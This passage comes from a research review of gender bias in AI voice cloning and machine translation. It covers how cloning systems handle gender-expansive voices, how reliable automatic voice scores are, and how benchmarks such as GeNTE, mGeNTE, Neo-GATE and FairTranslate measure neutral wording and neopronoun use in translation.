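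The two groups also come from different corpora, so microphones, background noise or reading style may explain part of the results. The three systems that did better with gender-expansive voices did so by almost the same amount, about 7 points, which might be because the four MAGES recordings were easier to copy. Recording quality can't be the whole explanation, since XTTS and LinaSpeech used the same recordings and did much worse with them. Those two systems may have been less able to copy the voices themselves, or to process some feature of the MAGES audio that the other systems could handle.

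Francis and colleagues suspect that the training data explains the difference. XTTS and LinaSpeech were trained on recordings of people reading aloud, while F5TTS and E2TTS were trained on a large collection of spontaneous speech, which probably includes more varied voices. This is plausible, but the comparison includes only two systems of each kind, and LinaSpeech is also smaller than the others. Training the same system separately on each type of speech, with everything else unchanged, would test the explanation properly.

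Researchers need both groups in one corpus to separate the effects of the voices from those of the recording conditions. The Palette of Transmasculine Voices has cisgender, trans and non-binary speakers, but its terms don't allow this use.

### How reliable automatic voice scores are

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use software to evaluate cloned voices. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes two standard scores. One is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the real and cloned voices, computed with the kind of software used for speaker verification. The other is the word error rate when a recognition system transcribes the clone, which shows whether the speech is intelligible.

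Francis and colleagues calculated similarity with three different embedding models for all 28 speakers. The table shows which group had significantly better scores.

| System | Listeners | ECAPA-TDNN | TitaNet | ReDimNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5TTS | gender-expansive | gender-expansive | neither | gender-expansive |
| E2TTS | gender-expansive | gender-expansive | gender-expansive | gender-expansive |
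| CosyVoice2 | gender-expansive | gender-expansive | neither | gender-expansive |
| Zonos | neither | gender-expansive | comparison | neither |
| XTTS | comparison | neither | neither | gender-expansive |
| LinaSpeech | comparison | comparison | comparison | comparison |

All three scores matched the listeners' judgements of E2TTS and LinaSpeech. For XTTS, the listeners heard a clear disadvantage for gender-expansive voices, but two of the scores showed no difference and the third was slightly better for these voices. A developer who checked XTTS with these scores alone would have missed this disadvantage. For Zonos, the three scores led to three different conclusions.

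Some of the disagreement may come from the design, because the software scored 14 speakers per group and the listeners heard only four. Using the software to score just the eight speakers the listeners heard would have made a cleaner comparison. This difference can't explain the disagreements between the three scores, since all three used the same clips.

Word error rates were low for most systems, so listeners could presumably understand the copies. LinaSpeech was the main exception, with 14.1% for gender-expansive voices and 7.2% for the comparison group. E2TTS also did worse with gender-expansive voices, at 4.0% against 2.1%. Francis and colleagues don't count this difference as significant, although their reported test statistic passes the usual threshold.

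A different type of software predicts how people would rate a recording's quality from 1 to 5. Francis and colleagues tried two such predictors. One, UTMOS, gave the comparison voices higher scores for all six systems. The other gave gender-expansive voices higher scores for CosyVoice2 and LinaSpeech, with no significant difference for the other four. The listeners' ratings can't show which predictor was right, because they measured similarity, and a copy can sound clear and natural without sounding like the original speaker.

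Francis and colleagues think the scores are unreliable because queer and trans voices are rare in the data used to develop them. That may be part of the reason, but in their results for five of the six systems, the three similarity scores agreed more closely on gender-expansive voices than on the comparison voices. If unfamiliar voices were the main problem, one would expect less agreement on the gender-expansive ones.

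Similarity scores are imperfect for other speakers too. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected about 125,000 judgements from 1,290 listeners on whether two recordings had the same speaker. The voices belonged to 100 American public figures, half labelled male and half female, and many of the recordings were clones or blends of two voices. Scores from ECAPA-TDNN and TitaNet each explained slightly less than 60% of the variation in judgements that was not due to chance differences between listeners.

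The scores also overstated how similar clones sounded to listeners. At the same high similarity score, listeners were less likely to hear one person in a pair that included a clone than in two real recordings. They heard two different people in 41% of responses when a clone was paired with real speech from the person it imitated, compared with 31% for two real recordings of one speaker. ECAPA-TDNN and TitaNet matched listeners about equally well for men and women, but Tang and Groh had no non-binary speakers to check.

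Another weakness of quality predictors is that they learn from people's ratings, and different groups rate differently. In *MOS-Bias*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that men rated a set of recordings 2.99 out of 5 on average, while women rated the same set 2.89. The gap was widest for poor recordings. A predictor trained on everyone's average came closer to the men's ratings than the women's, even though more women than men had rated the typical clip.

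The difference of 0.10 between male and female listeners is about as large as the biggest gap in UTMOS scores between gender-expansive and comparison voices, so a different mix of listeners in the training data might have changed that result. Non-binary listeners may well differ too. Netzorg and colleagues cite earlier work in which trans and gender-expansive people described the gender of voices with a wider range of words and ratings than others did. Ren and colleagues built an improved predictor that gives separate scores for male and female listeners, but its input for the listener's gender is either 1 or 0, so it has no setting for anyone else.

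## Experiments on translating without marking gender

Gender-neutral translation has two steps. The translator decides whether the original leaves a person's gender open and, if it does, looks for existing words that are neither masculine nor feminine. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, give four Spanish versions of "Working as a teacher makes me happy":

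| Version | Spanish |
|---|---|
| Masculine | Trabajar como profesor me hace contento |
| Feminine | Trabajar como profesora me hace contenta |
| Neutral synonyms | Trabajar como docente me hace feliz |
| Neutral rewording | Trabajar como persona que enseña me procura mucha alegría |

The last one means "Working as a person who teaches gives me a lot of joy". Even a small slip, such as the feminine article in *como una docente*, marks the speaker as a woman again. The feminine version would have been right if the original had said that the speaker was a woman.

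### Sentences from the European Parliament

Much of the research uses GeNTE, an English–Italian test set introduced in *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023). Its 1,500 sentences come from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings and their translations. Half the sentences leave gender open. The other half contain a clue such as "Mrs" or "him" and should be translated with masculine or feminine forms, so a system that neutralises everything can't get a perfect score.

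The team found candidate sentences with search patterns and sorted them by hand. They treated masculine words used for people in general as leaving gender open, so "It is up to an accused employer to prove his innocence" needs a neutral translation despite "his". The team also edited sentences that mention several people, so that everyone in a sentence needs the same treatment. This simplifies scoring, but the set therefore has no sentence about, for example, a woman and a colleague whose gender is unknown.

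The Parliament's Italian translation used gendered forms in 97.2% of the sentences. Three professional translators edited these translations, changing only the words about people. Each worked 14 hours at €60 an hour, for a total cost of about €2,500. All three also worked separately on the same 200 sentences, and their versions were identical only about 14% of the time. For "all my colleagues", one wrote "the other members", another "each colleague" and the third "all the people I work with". When a sentence mentioned someone's sister, two of them gave up, and the third wrote that the two people were closely related.

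*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* extends GeNTE to Spanish, German and Greek under the name mGeNTE. Each language has 1,500 sentences, half of them open, and its own three translators. The four languages share 987 of the English sentences, which helps researchers compare the languages.

### Judging neutrality automatically

Ordinary translation scores don't show whether a translation is neutral. The GeNTE team needed neutral machine translations to demonstrate this, but DeepL and Amazon Translate had produced gendered output for all but one of 100 open sentences. The team therefore inserted the translators' neutral wording into the systems' output and scored each result against both a neutral and a gendered reference. BLEU, which measures word overlap, was higher against the neutral reference for only about 52% of these sentences, little better than chance. COMET, which uses a neural network to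 compare meanings, was slightly higher against the gendered reference, presumably because the two references mean almost the same thing.

The team then trained a classifier to label Italian sentences as gendered or neutral, using 380,000 sentences written by GPT-3.5. It was right about 87% to 90% of the time. Its only input is the Italian sentence, so it can't be used to check whether the English called for neutral wording or whether the translation is good. As Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation*, it would label *Sono triste* ("I am sad") as neutral even if the English were "I am happy".

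Piergentili and colleagues replaced the classifier with general-purpose language models. In the most detailed version of their method, the model reads the English and the translation and lists every phrase that refers to people. It marks each phrase as masculine, feminine or neutral, checks it against the English, and then labels the whole sentence. For example, GPT-4o marked *los ciudadanos* ("the citizens") as masculine and wrong, because the English gave no gender. Listing the phrases first made the judgements more accurate. On human translations into Italian, GPT-4o was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the classifier.

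Machine translations are the real test, since they can be neutral in one phrase and gendered in the next. The mGeNTE team checked GPT-4o against 1,000 machine translations that native speakers had labelled:

| Language | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 96% | 0.94 |
| Italian | 92% | 0.87 |
| German | 89% | 0.85 |
| Greek | 89% | 0.80 |
| All four | 92% | 0.87 |

F1 combines precision (how many of the sentences given a label deserve it) with recall (how many of the sentences that deserve the label get it):

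F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average for the two labels, so a judge can't score well just by getting the more common one right.

Half of the 1,000 sentences contained a gender clue and were probably easy to judge. If GPT-4o made all its mistakes on the other half, its error rate there would be 22% in German and Greek, twice the overall rate. Small differences between systems in those languages are therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

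The judge also labels a translation gendered if even one phrase is gendered, and it doesn't assess whether the neutral wording sounds natural.

### Recognising the need and meeting it

Systems almost never produce neutral translations unless someone asks for them. Savoldi and colleagues had DeepL, Amazon Translate and GPT-4 translate open GeNTE sentences without asking for neutral wording. Only about 3% of the translations were even partly neutral. When the prompt included three examples of neutral translation, GPT-4 made 65% to 70% of its translations fully neutral and another 15% or so partly neutral. It did almost as well when none of the gendered words in the examples appeared in the test.

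Every sentence in that experiment called for neutral wording, so GPT-4 never had to decide when to use it. In the mGeNTE experiment, five models with publicly available weights first had to label each English sentence as gendered or neutral, and then translate it accordingly. The prompt stated the rule and gave two examples of each kind. The team also tried adding a short description of the model's role, a list of neutral-wording techniques, or both.

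The table gives macro F1 scores for the labels. It shows Italian and Greek separately because the models produced the fewest correct neutral translations in those languages.

| Model | Parameters | Labels, Italian | Labels, Greek | Labels, all four languages | Neutral translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 | best overall |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | second in Spanish and Italian |
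| Phi 4 | 14 billion | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.88 | second in German and Greek |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | weaker |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | weaker |

All five models were good at recognising when a sentence called for neutral wording, but they did not produce it consistently. In many cases, a model translated fewer than half of the sentences it had labelled "neutral" with neutral wording. Only Qwen in Spanish and German, and Phi in German, were more consistent. The models usually gave gendered sentences the correct masculine or feminine forms.

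Greek was also the language the models translated worst in general, but their overall translation quality in Italian was about as good as in Spanish and German. Part of the explanation may be the number of gendered words. The Italian references for open sentences contain 2.9 gendered words on average, and the German ones 1.8. Suppose a system neutralises each word successfully 80% of the time, independently of the others:

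Italian: 0.8^2.9 ≈ 52% of sentences fully neutral
German: 0.8^1.8 ≈ 67% of sentences fully neutral

Real errors aren't independent, because words that agree grammatically tend to be wrong together. The number of words can't be the whole explanation either, since the models did better in Spanish than in Greek even though Spanish has more words per sentence (2.6).

Neutral translation worked best when the prompt included both additions and worst when it included neither. The larger models gained most from the additions, and without them Llama 3.3 did no better than the small models. The results are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary user would get, since few people write a page of instructions before asking for a translation.

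### Why a correct label doesn't help

The mGeNTE team also measured which parts of the prompt most influenced Qwen's output. They worked backward through the network to calculate how sensitive the output was to each word of the input.

The statement of the rule had by far the most influence on the label. The sentence being translated had surprisingly little, though somewhat more when it contained a word like "he" or "her". The team suspects that Qwen checks for such words and chooses "neutral" if it finds none. This shortcut works well on this test, where the sentences that leave gender open are mostly the ones without such words, but it would fail on the example of the accused employer and "his innocence". The high label scores may therefore overstate how well the models understand when gender is open.

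The neutral examples, the list of techniques and the rule influenced the translation most. The label "neutral" had about as much influence on translations that turned out gendered as on those that turned out neutral. Writing the label evidently didn't make Qwen use neutral wording, which helps explain the gap between labels and translations. The team ran this analysis only on Qwen, so the other models may work differently.

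### Newer models

Later models still tend to choose the masculine. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested systems including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on Basque, which has neutral words for occupations. All of them preferred masculine forms when translating these words into Spanish and French. This result doesn't show how well they would follow an instruction to avoid gender. Newer models have since overtaken the three named here.

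Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) found a similar masculine default from English into Greek, German and Spanish, with more exceptions in Dutch. Their test set, GENDEROUS, includes sentences with the pronoun "their", which can refer to a non-binary person. When they asked for alternative translations, they got more varied and more neutral ones in all four languages.

Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, close the gap between recognising and producing gender-fair wording in translation from Italian into German. Their paper appears in the proceedings of EAMT's *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)* (2026). The test sentences were based on legal and administrative texts and used 12 kinds of gender-fair wording. With reasoning switched on, the model was better at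 replacing pairs of masculine and feminine forms with wording that includes everyone, but it was no more consistent within a sentence and no better at judging translations.

### Neutral translation into English

Singular "they" should make translation into English easier. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) tested translation from six languages whose pronouns don't show gender: Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Some of the 3,950 test items make clear who the pronoun refers to, and so whether it should be "he" or "she". In the rest, the pronoun could refer to either of two people. In one Finnish item, the king is a Muslim, the queen is a Christian, and *hän* ("he" or "she") is helpful and kind.

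GPT-4 got 89.3% of the solvable items right but only 36.0% of all items. Solvable items make up 39.7% of the set, so its accuracy on the others follows:

(36.0% − 0.397 × 89.3%) / 0.603 ≈ 1%

Part of this failure may come from the answer key, which uses "one" as its neutral pronoun, as in "One is helpful and kind", because "they" could also mean several people. Few English speakers would use "one" this way, and GPT-4 could not have predicted that it was the expected answer. But GPT-4 also showed a real bias, choosing masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones in sentences about leadership and professional success.

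Zahraei and Emami then trained mBART-50, a much smaller translation model, on 1,810 of their items, which they expanded to 5,430 by varying the sentence structure. It scored 87.6% on the test items, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4. A small amount of suitable data can therefore change how a system translates, although some of the gain must come from learning to write "one". After the training, the model's COMET scores on ordinary text fell in all six languages.

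### Changing individual neurons

Another approach changes the model's internal activity while it writes. You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, looked for neurons (single units in a network) that respond mainly to masculine, feminine or neutral English. They ran thousands of sentences of each kind through two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and recorded how active each neuron was. One of their three measures was the standardised difference:

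d = (mean for one gender − mean for the other two) / √(average of the two variances)

A high *d* means that a neuron is clearly more active for one kind of sentence than for the others. Most such neurons were in the first few layers of the network. The team then asked the models to rewrite sentences in one form (masculine, feminine or neutral) while switching off the neurons for the other two. This controlled the wording more precisely than two earlier methods did.

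The experiment involved rewriting English, where neutral wording mostly means using words like "they" and "person". In Italian, the model would also have to find a sentence structure that avoids gender agreement, and switching off masculine neurons may not help with that. Still, the method is worth trying in translation because it acts directly on the output, where the mGeNTE models failed.

### What a neutral translation offers non-binary people

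A system that does well on these tests would misgender non-binary people less often when the original doesn't give their gender. That would be a big improvement on 3%. But the tests can't show whether a system gives people the forms they use. GeNTE and mGeNTE have no category for a person known to be non-binary, since every sentence is masculine, feminine or open. The most detailed mGeNTE prompt included an instruction to avoid new endings, so a model that wrote *maestrə* for someone who uses the schwa would have broken it. People disagree about whether neutral wording is enough for such a person.

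A translation can also be neutral by accident. In the same workshop proceedings, Manuel Lardelli examines Italian translations of *Schwindel*, a German novel by Hengameh Yaghoobifarah with a non-binary character who uses the pronoun *dey*. Conventional translation systems left out 63 of 72 subject pronouns, as Italian grammar allows. A sentence with no other gendered word would then read as neutral. Where the systems couldn't drop the pronoun, they misgendered the character. All 12 object pronouns became feminine, and 12 of the 24 nouns for the character became feminine and 12 masculine.

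Parliamentary speech is also an unusually easy setting for neutral wording. According to *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation*, people accept such wording most in institutional language. Before building GeNTE, its creators asked 98 people to compare neutral and gendered Italian translations. The neutral version was preferred in 42.5% of answers and the gendered one in 21%, while the rest expressed no preference. But respondents favoured neutral wording mainly in formal situations, and the researchers suspect that support for inclusive language influenced the answers.

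Many of the neutral references would sound odd in conversation. For example, one Spanish translator replaced "Madam President" with *Con la venia de la Presidencia* ("with the permission of the Presidency"). The gendered words in the open sentences are also mostly plurals, such as "citizens" and "colleagues". Spanish can replace "the European citizens" with *la ciudadanía europea* ("the European citizenry"), but a collective noun can't describe one person.

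Even in parliamentary text, neutral wording can be awkward. The three raters in the GPT-4 experiment, all researchers familiar with neutral language, agreed almost perfectly on whether a translation was neutral (0.89, where 1 is full agreement) but much less on whether it was acceptable (0.48 on a similar scale). In one sentence, GPT-4 translated "journalists" as *persone che lavorano nel giornalismo* ("people who work in journalism"). Two raters found the sentence borderline because it repeated *persone*, and the third rejected it, partly because not everyone who works in journalism is a journalist. Overall, the raters considered 20% to 30% of GPT-4's neutral wordings borderline or not fully satisfactory.

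All these experiments used written text. In direct speech translation, the speaker's voice might interfere with an instruction to use neutral wording, as it did with gender tags.

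## Experiments on translating with new pronouns and word endings

Neutral wording uses words that are common in a translation system's training text, but new forms such as *maestrə* and *xier* hardly occur there. The system has to produce these forms wherever they are needed and leave other words unchanged. Piergentili and colleagues suggest that this might be hard because the characters may be missing from the training text, software may split the words into unusual fragments, and there is no agreed standard for the forms.

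### Teaching a system a placeholder

An early experiment in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2020) worked around the lack of a standard form by teaching English–Spanish and English–German systems to write placeholders. In Spanish, "the trainer" became *DEF entrenadorW_END*, where DEF stands for the article and W_END for the ending. A simple program could later turn this into *le entrenadore* or whatever form the user wants.

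The team took ordinary translation systems and trained them briefly on a few hundred artificial sentences, such as "The trainer finished their work". Most versions of this training data had a gender tag after the job title, so a system could learn to use the placeholders after a "neutral" tag.

The test used 1,826 WinoMT sentence patterns with "they", "them" or "their" as the pronoun. Each sentence mentions two people, as in "The developer argued with the designer because they did not like the design", and the pronoun refers to one of them. The table shows how often the translations used a neutral form for that person, and the percentage-point increase in neutral forms for the other person after the extra training.

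| Extra training sentences | Right person, Spanish | Right person, German | Other person, Spanish | Other person, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 2.7% | – | – |
| One person, no tag | 6.4% | 13.5% | +3.9 | +28.8 |
| One person, with tag | 25.4% | 27.3% | +25.1 | +28.2 |
| Two people, with tags | 38.8% | 20.2% | +10.0 | +18.7 |
| Two tagged job titles and nothing else | 56.5% | 19.4% | +0.7 | +4.4 |

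The original systems scored above zero only because some sentences contain words like "someone". Systems trained on tagged sentences about one person learned to use the placeholders for everybody. In Spanish, neutral forms became 21 points more frequent for the right person and 25 points more frequent for the other person. Training on bare pairs of job titles almost eliminated this overuse and gave the best Spanish result, but the German system then used the placeholders less often for the right person. Saunders and colleagues suspect this happened because the German pairs no longer included a neutral word for "their".

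On the original WinoMT sentences, nearly all of them masculine or feminine, the best systems reached 83% in Spanish and 84% in German. The neutral scores are lower, probably because the systems had never seen most of the test's job titles with a placeholder. The task was also easier than ordinary translation because each system only chose between gender variants of a translation it had already written. The researchers had added the placeholder forms to the options, so the system didn't have to come up with them itself. With that help, a few hundred examples were enough to teach a system when to pick a new form, at least in Spanish.

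### How Neo-GATE scores a translation

Piergentili and colleagues built Neo-GATE, an Italian test set with 2,479 placeholders and 841 English sentences that give no clue to anyone's gender.

One sentence is "The department chair said they might hire new professors". With asterisks, the reference is *L\* direttor\* del dipartimento ha detto che potrebbero assumere nuov\* professor\**. It has four annotated words, for "the", "chair", "new" and "professors". The scoring program looks for each of them in its masculine, feminine or new form. Coverage and accuracy work as they do with MuST-SHE, except that only the new form counts as correct. Multiplying the two gives a third score:

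weighted accuracy = coverage × accuracy = words found in the new form / annotated words

Here is how four possible translations would score:

| "The chair" | "New professors" | Coverage | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L\* direttor\* | nuov\* professor\* | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| L\* direttor\* | nuovi professori | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| L\* direttor\* | nuovi docenti | 75% | 67% | 50% |
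| L\* direttor\* | altro personale docente | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Using *docenti*, a neutral word for teachers, instead of the masculine *professori* raises accuracy from 50% to 67%, although the system writes no more new endings. Weighted accuracy stays the same, so it is the better score for comparing systems.

But neutral wording does not raise weighted accuracy. The translation with *altro personale docente* ("more teaching staff") misgenders nobody, yet it scores no higher than the one with *nuovi professori*. Subtracting weighted accuracy from coverage distinguishes the two, because it gives the share of annotated words that came out masculine or feminine. That share is 0% with *altro personale docente* and 50% with *nuovi professori*.

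None of these scores penalises a system for putting new endings where they don't belong. If it writes *tavol\** instead of *tavolo* for "table", an Italian reader will stumble, but the weighted accuracy doesn't change. Piergentili and colleagues therefore also count mis-generations, which are new endings on words that weren't annotated. They give the count as a percentage, apparently of the annotated words, so it can exceed 100%.

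The mis-generation score is a little too strict. A translator could reasonably call the department chair *l\* cap\** ("the head"), but *cap\** would count as a mis-generation because the annotated word is *direttor\**.

### The 2024 results

Piergentili and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three models with public weights: Mixtral, Llama 2 and Tower, a small model specialised in translation. They tried the asterisk and a version of the schwa that uses *ə* in the singular and *ɜ* in the plural. The simplest prompt specified which character should replace masculine and feminine endings in words for people. Other prompts added one, four or eight example translations. The table shows weighted accuracy.

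| Model | Asterisk, no examples | Schwa, no examples | Best result with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.60% | 28.24% | 58.78% (schwa) |
| Mixtral | 13.35% | 8.35% | 48.97% (asterisk) |
| Tower | 0% | 0% | 13.44% (schwa) |
| Llama 2 | 0.32% | under 0.4% | 5.40% (asterisk) |

These models are long out of date, but their mistakes are still informative. When asked to use asterisks and given no examples, GPT-4 gave only about 14% of the annotated words a masculine or feminine form. Another 43% didn't appear in any of the three expected forms, because the model used different wording or misspelled the new form. Its mis-generation score was 45.78%, which means it put slightly more asterisks on other words than on the right ones.

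Tower had the highest coverage (78%) and was nearly as good as GPT-4 at ordinary translation into Italian, but it did not follow the instruction and used masculine and feminine forms throughout. Giving it examples helped a little.

Mixtral sometimes put the schwa almost everywhere. For "I hope the shaman can help us", it wrote *sperə* instead of *spero* ("I hope"), a verb form that has no gender. In another sentence, "to remain silent" became *rimanerə in silenziə*, with a schwa on both the verb and the noun "silence". In the setting these sentences come from, Mixtral produced more than 13 mis-generations for every correct new form.

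Scores depended heavily on the layout of the examples. With a single asterisk example that gave only the English and the new form, GPT-4 scored 45%. It scored 22% when the example also included a masculine translation and the model had to write one too, and under 4% with both a masculine and a feminine translation. With eight examples, the layout that included a masculine translation worked best. A low score from one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't write the forms.

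### Later Italian models

More recent results come from CALAMITA, a set of Italian language tests built by more than 80 contributors. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) reports how four open models did on it. Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues designed the part on gender-fair language, described in *GFG* (2024). It includes Neo-GATE, with a simpler schwa that uses *ə* for both singular and plural. In one task, the model translates from English, and in another, it rewrites a masculine Italian sentence with the schwa.

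| Model | Translation | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 53% |
| ANITA 8B | 35% | 54% |
| Minerva 7B | 28% | 45% |

These scores are weighted accuracies. The translation scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because a single letter is easier to use than two and the prompts differed. Still, the small Llama 3.1 scored almost eight times as high as the best result for Llama 2, which had nearly nine times as many parameters, and the simpler schwa probably can't explain so large a difference. ANITA had extra training in Italian and Minerva was built for it, but both did worse at translation than the Llama model of similar size, perhaps because hardly any of the Italian text they were trained on contained a schwa.

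Rewriting is easier than translating partly because the input already contains the expected words. A model that changes only their endings will automatically get high coverage, while a translator may choose a different noun.

Nissim and colleagues also read 50 outputs per task from the largest model. Its Neo-GATE translations used inclusive forms for everyone in 46% of cases and were fully gendered in 26%. The model scored high on rewriting but still made many errors. In 29% of the rewritten sentences, it put the schwa on unrelated or already neutral words, as in *pazientə* for *paziente* ("patient"). In 28%, it put the schwa on the right word but got the form wrong, for example writing *delə* instead of *dellə* ("of the").

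### French and singular "they"

In Neo-GATE tests, the prompt tells the model to use the new endings for everyone, but a translator normally has to work out from the text who needs them. *FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) tests this with 2,418 English–French sentence pairs about 62 occupations. Each French sentence has a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version, so 806 pairs are inclusive. In one inclusive pair, the English refers to a dietitian and "their patients", and the French uses *ce.tte diététicien.ne*.

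The researchers tried four prompts. The plain one asked only for a translation. The "moral" prompt added that the model was free of gender bias and LGBTQA+ friendly. The "linguistic" prompt listed forms such as *iel* and *étudiant·e*, and the last combined both additions. The table shows how many of the 806 translations contained any inclusive form.

| Model | Plain | Moral | Linguistic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
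| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 9 | 29 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 10 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 19 | 12 | 86 |

Jourdan and colleagues conclude that the models are unable to adopt recent French practice. The results for the plain prompt show that models hardly ever use these forms by default, but the other prompts don't test ability well. The linguistic prompt told the models to apply the forms "only if explicitly requested", but never requested them. The researchers had also added an instruction to use the masculine or feminine otherwise, because the models had started making every sentence neutral. So the models seem to have used neutral forms readily until the prompt discouraged them.

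In addition, five of the 13 English sentences for each occupation, such as one about an engineer who works at an industrial site, contain no clue to the person's gender. The English is identical in all three versions of these sentences and only the French differs, so the models had no way to tell which version was wanted. These sentences make up 310 of the 806 inclusive ones. Even if all 86 of Llama 3.3's successes were among the other 496, its success rate on those would be only 17%, compared with 11% for the whole set.

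The count may also have missed some successes. Its listed search terms use full stops, as in *un.e*, while the prompt used mid-dots, as in *un·e*. Unless the software treated the two spellings as equivalent, it would have missed forms that a model copied from the prompt.

A separate finding about singular "they" is more convincing. In 246 of the inclusive sentences, the English refers to the person as "they". Gemma mostly translated this as a plural, usually *ils*. Even with the more detailed prompts, nearly half of its translations were plural, and the other models often did worse. If "The nurse said they were tired" becomes *L'infirmier a dit qu'ils étaient fatigués*, a French reader will think other people were tired. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that a plural reading is possible in some of their sentences, though not in most. Training the model to use *iel* wouldn't solve this problem,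 because the error comes from treating the English "they" as plural.

### German nouns without instructions

The gender star is much more common in German than the schwa is in Italian, so one might expect it to appear in translations occasionally. In *Building Bridges*, Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher (2024) checked the output of eight systems, including GPT-4 and two commercial services, for the star and for neutral wording. They did not test neopronouns.

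They first had the systems translate 115 nouns for people, such as "counsellor", without context. In the singular, 93% to 96% of the translations were masculine, 2% to 4% were feminine and at most 2% were neutral or had a star. In the plural, 4% to 8% were neutral, since German has more neutral plurals in everyday use.

Adding context made little difference. Lardelli and colleagues chose passages from Wikipedia and the European Parliament in which the people's gender was unknown or mixed, and had GPT-3.5 and DeepL translate them. About 85% of the nouns came out masculine and about 15% neutral. The neutral ones were mostly words that German speakers use anyway, such as *Reisende* ("travellers"). In 215 parliamentary passages, GPT-3.5 used a gender-inclusive form once.

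Nobody had asked for inclusive forms, so this is evidence about what the systems do by default. Systems tend to pick the most probable word. If 5% of German texts had *Berater\*innen* and 95% had the masculine *Berater*, a system that always chose the more probable form would write *Berater*. The form with the star could become several times more common in training text and still never appear in a translation, unless the user or the surrounding text called for it.

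The same study shows that such forms can be hard to count automatically. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label the gender of the translated nouns, each recognised only 3 of the 26 neutral ones. GPT-4o later succeeded with mGeNTE because it was a newer model and was given more detailed instructions.

### Keeping to a pronoun once it is given

Translating a longer text with a neopronoun requires consistency. Once an interview has introduced someone with the pronoun *xier*, the system should use *xier* in every later sentence. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, tested this consistency in German, without translation, on seven language models ranging from small BERT models to Llama 3.3 70B.

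In each test item, the model has to fill a gap with *er* ("he"), *sie* ("she") or one of the neopronouns *xier* and *en*. An example is *Dier Tierarzt\*in sagte, dass \_\_\_ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet* ("The vet said that \_\_\_ doesn't work at weekends"). The researchers insert each pronoun in turn and take the sentence with the highest average probability as the model's answer. Half of the noun forms are masculine or feminine, and the other half are gender-neutral, like *dier Tierarzt\*in*.

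Given only this sentence, the models almost always chose the right pronoun after masculine and feminine nouns. After gender-neutral nouns, they almost never chose either of the two neopronouns, although either would have counted as correct. They evidently hadn't learned that a noun with a star goes with a neopronoun.

When an earlier sentence used a neopronoun for the vet, the models could often reuse it, although they would never produce one without such a cue.

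The task became much harder when up to five sentences about a second person came in between. Errors increased for all pronouns, including *er* and *sie*, and most of them gave the vet the other person's pronoun. In a translated conversation, a system that made this mistake could misgender both speakers. People who filled in the gaps in 600 of the items made no mistakes.

| Pronoun | Correct choices, averaged over zero to five intervening sentences |
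|---|---|
| er | 66.5% |
| sie | 63.2% |
| xier | 66.7% |
| en | 23.5% |

The average for *xier* is as high as for the traditional pronouns, but its results varied much more. The scoring method may also have raised its average, because language models process a rare word like *xier* in several fragments. Once some fragments are given, the rest are easy to predict, which raises the average probability. This effect can't be overwhelming, since the models still avoided *xier* when no earlier sentence had used it.

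Mewes and colleagues left out chat models and reasoning models, which people are more likely to use for translation. They cite an English study, Gautam (2026), in which reasoning models barely did better than chance when several people were involved. Confusing one person with another may therefore be a more lasting problem than unfamiliarity with the pronouns.

### Training on more examples

Further training could make a model use the forms by default, avoiding the inconvenience of giving it examples in every prompt. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) tried such training in Polish in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*. They use "gender-inclusive" to mean text that names both men and women, so their data doesn't cover non-binary people, but their experiment is still a useful guide to how much data such training needs.

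One study trained several models on two tasks, correcting masculine-only Polish and translating between Polish and English. The correction task had 23,532 training examples written by experts. The best model's F1 score rose from under 3% to 60%, but the model still missed 44% of the necessary changes.

Wróblewska and Żuk had only 1,728 translation examples for both directions together. Training raised the best BLEU score for translation into English from 50.0 to 57.6. For translation into inclusive Polish, the best trained model scored 35.0, while the same model scored 43.2 when it only saw a few examples in the prompt. BLEU doesn't measure inclusive forms separately, so the drop shows that the translations as a whole moved further from the references. They think the model learned the small set of examples too closely and lost some of its existing ability to translate.

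Zahraei and Emami's neutral-pronoun training also lowered the quality of ordinary translation. Saunders and colleagues had avoided this problem with even less data. Their systems could change only the gender of an existing translation, so ordinary translation quality stayed within 0.3 BLEU points of the original in the masculine and feminine experiments. This approach is sensible for new endings too. One component would write the translation, and another, trained on a few thousand corrections, would change the endings of words about people.

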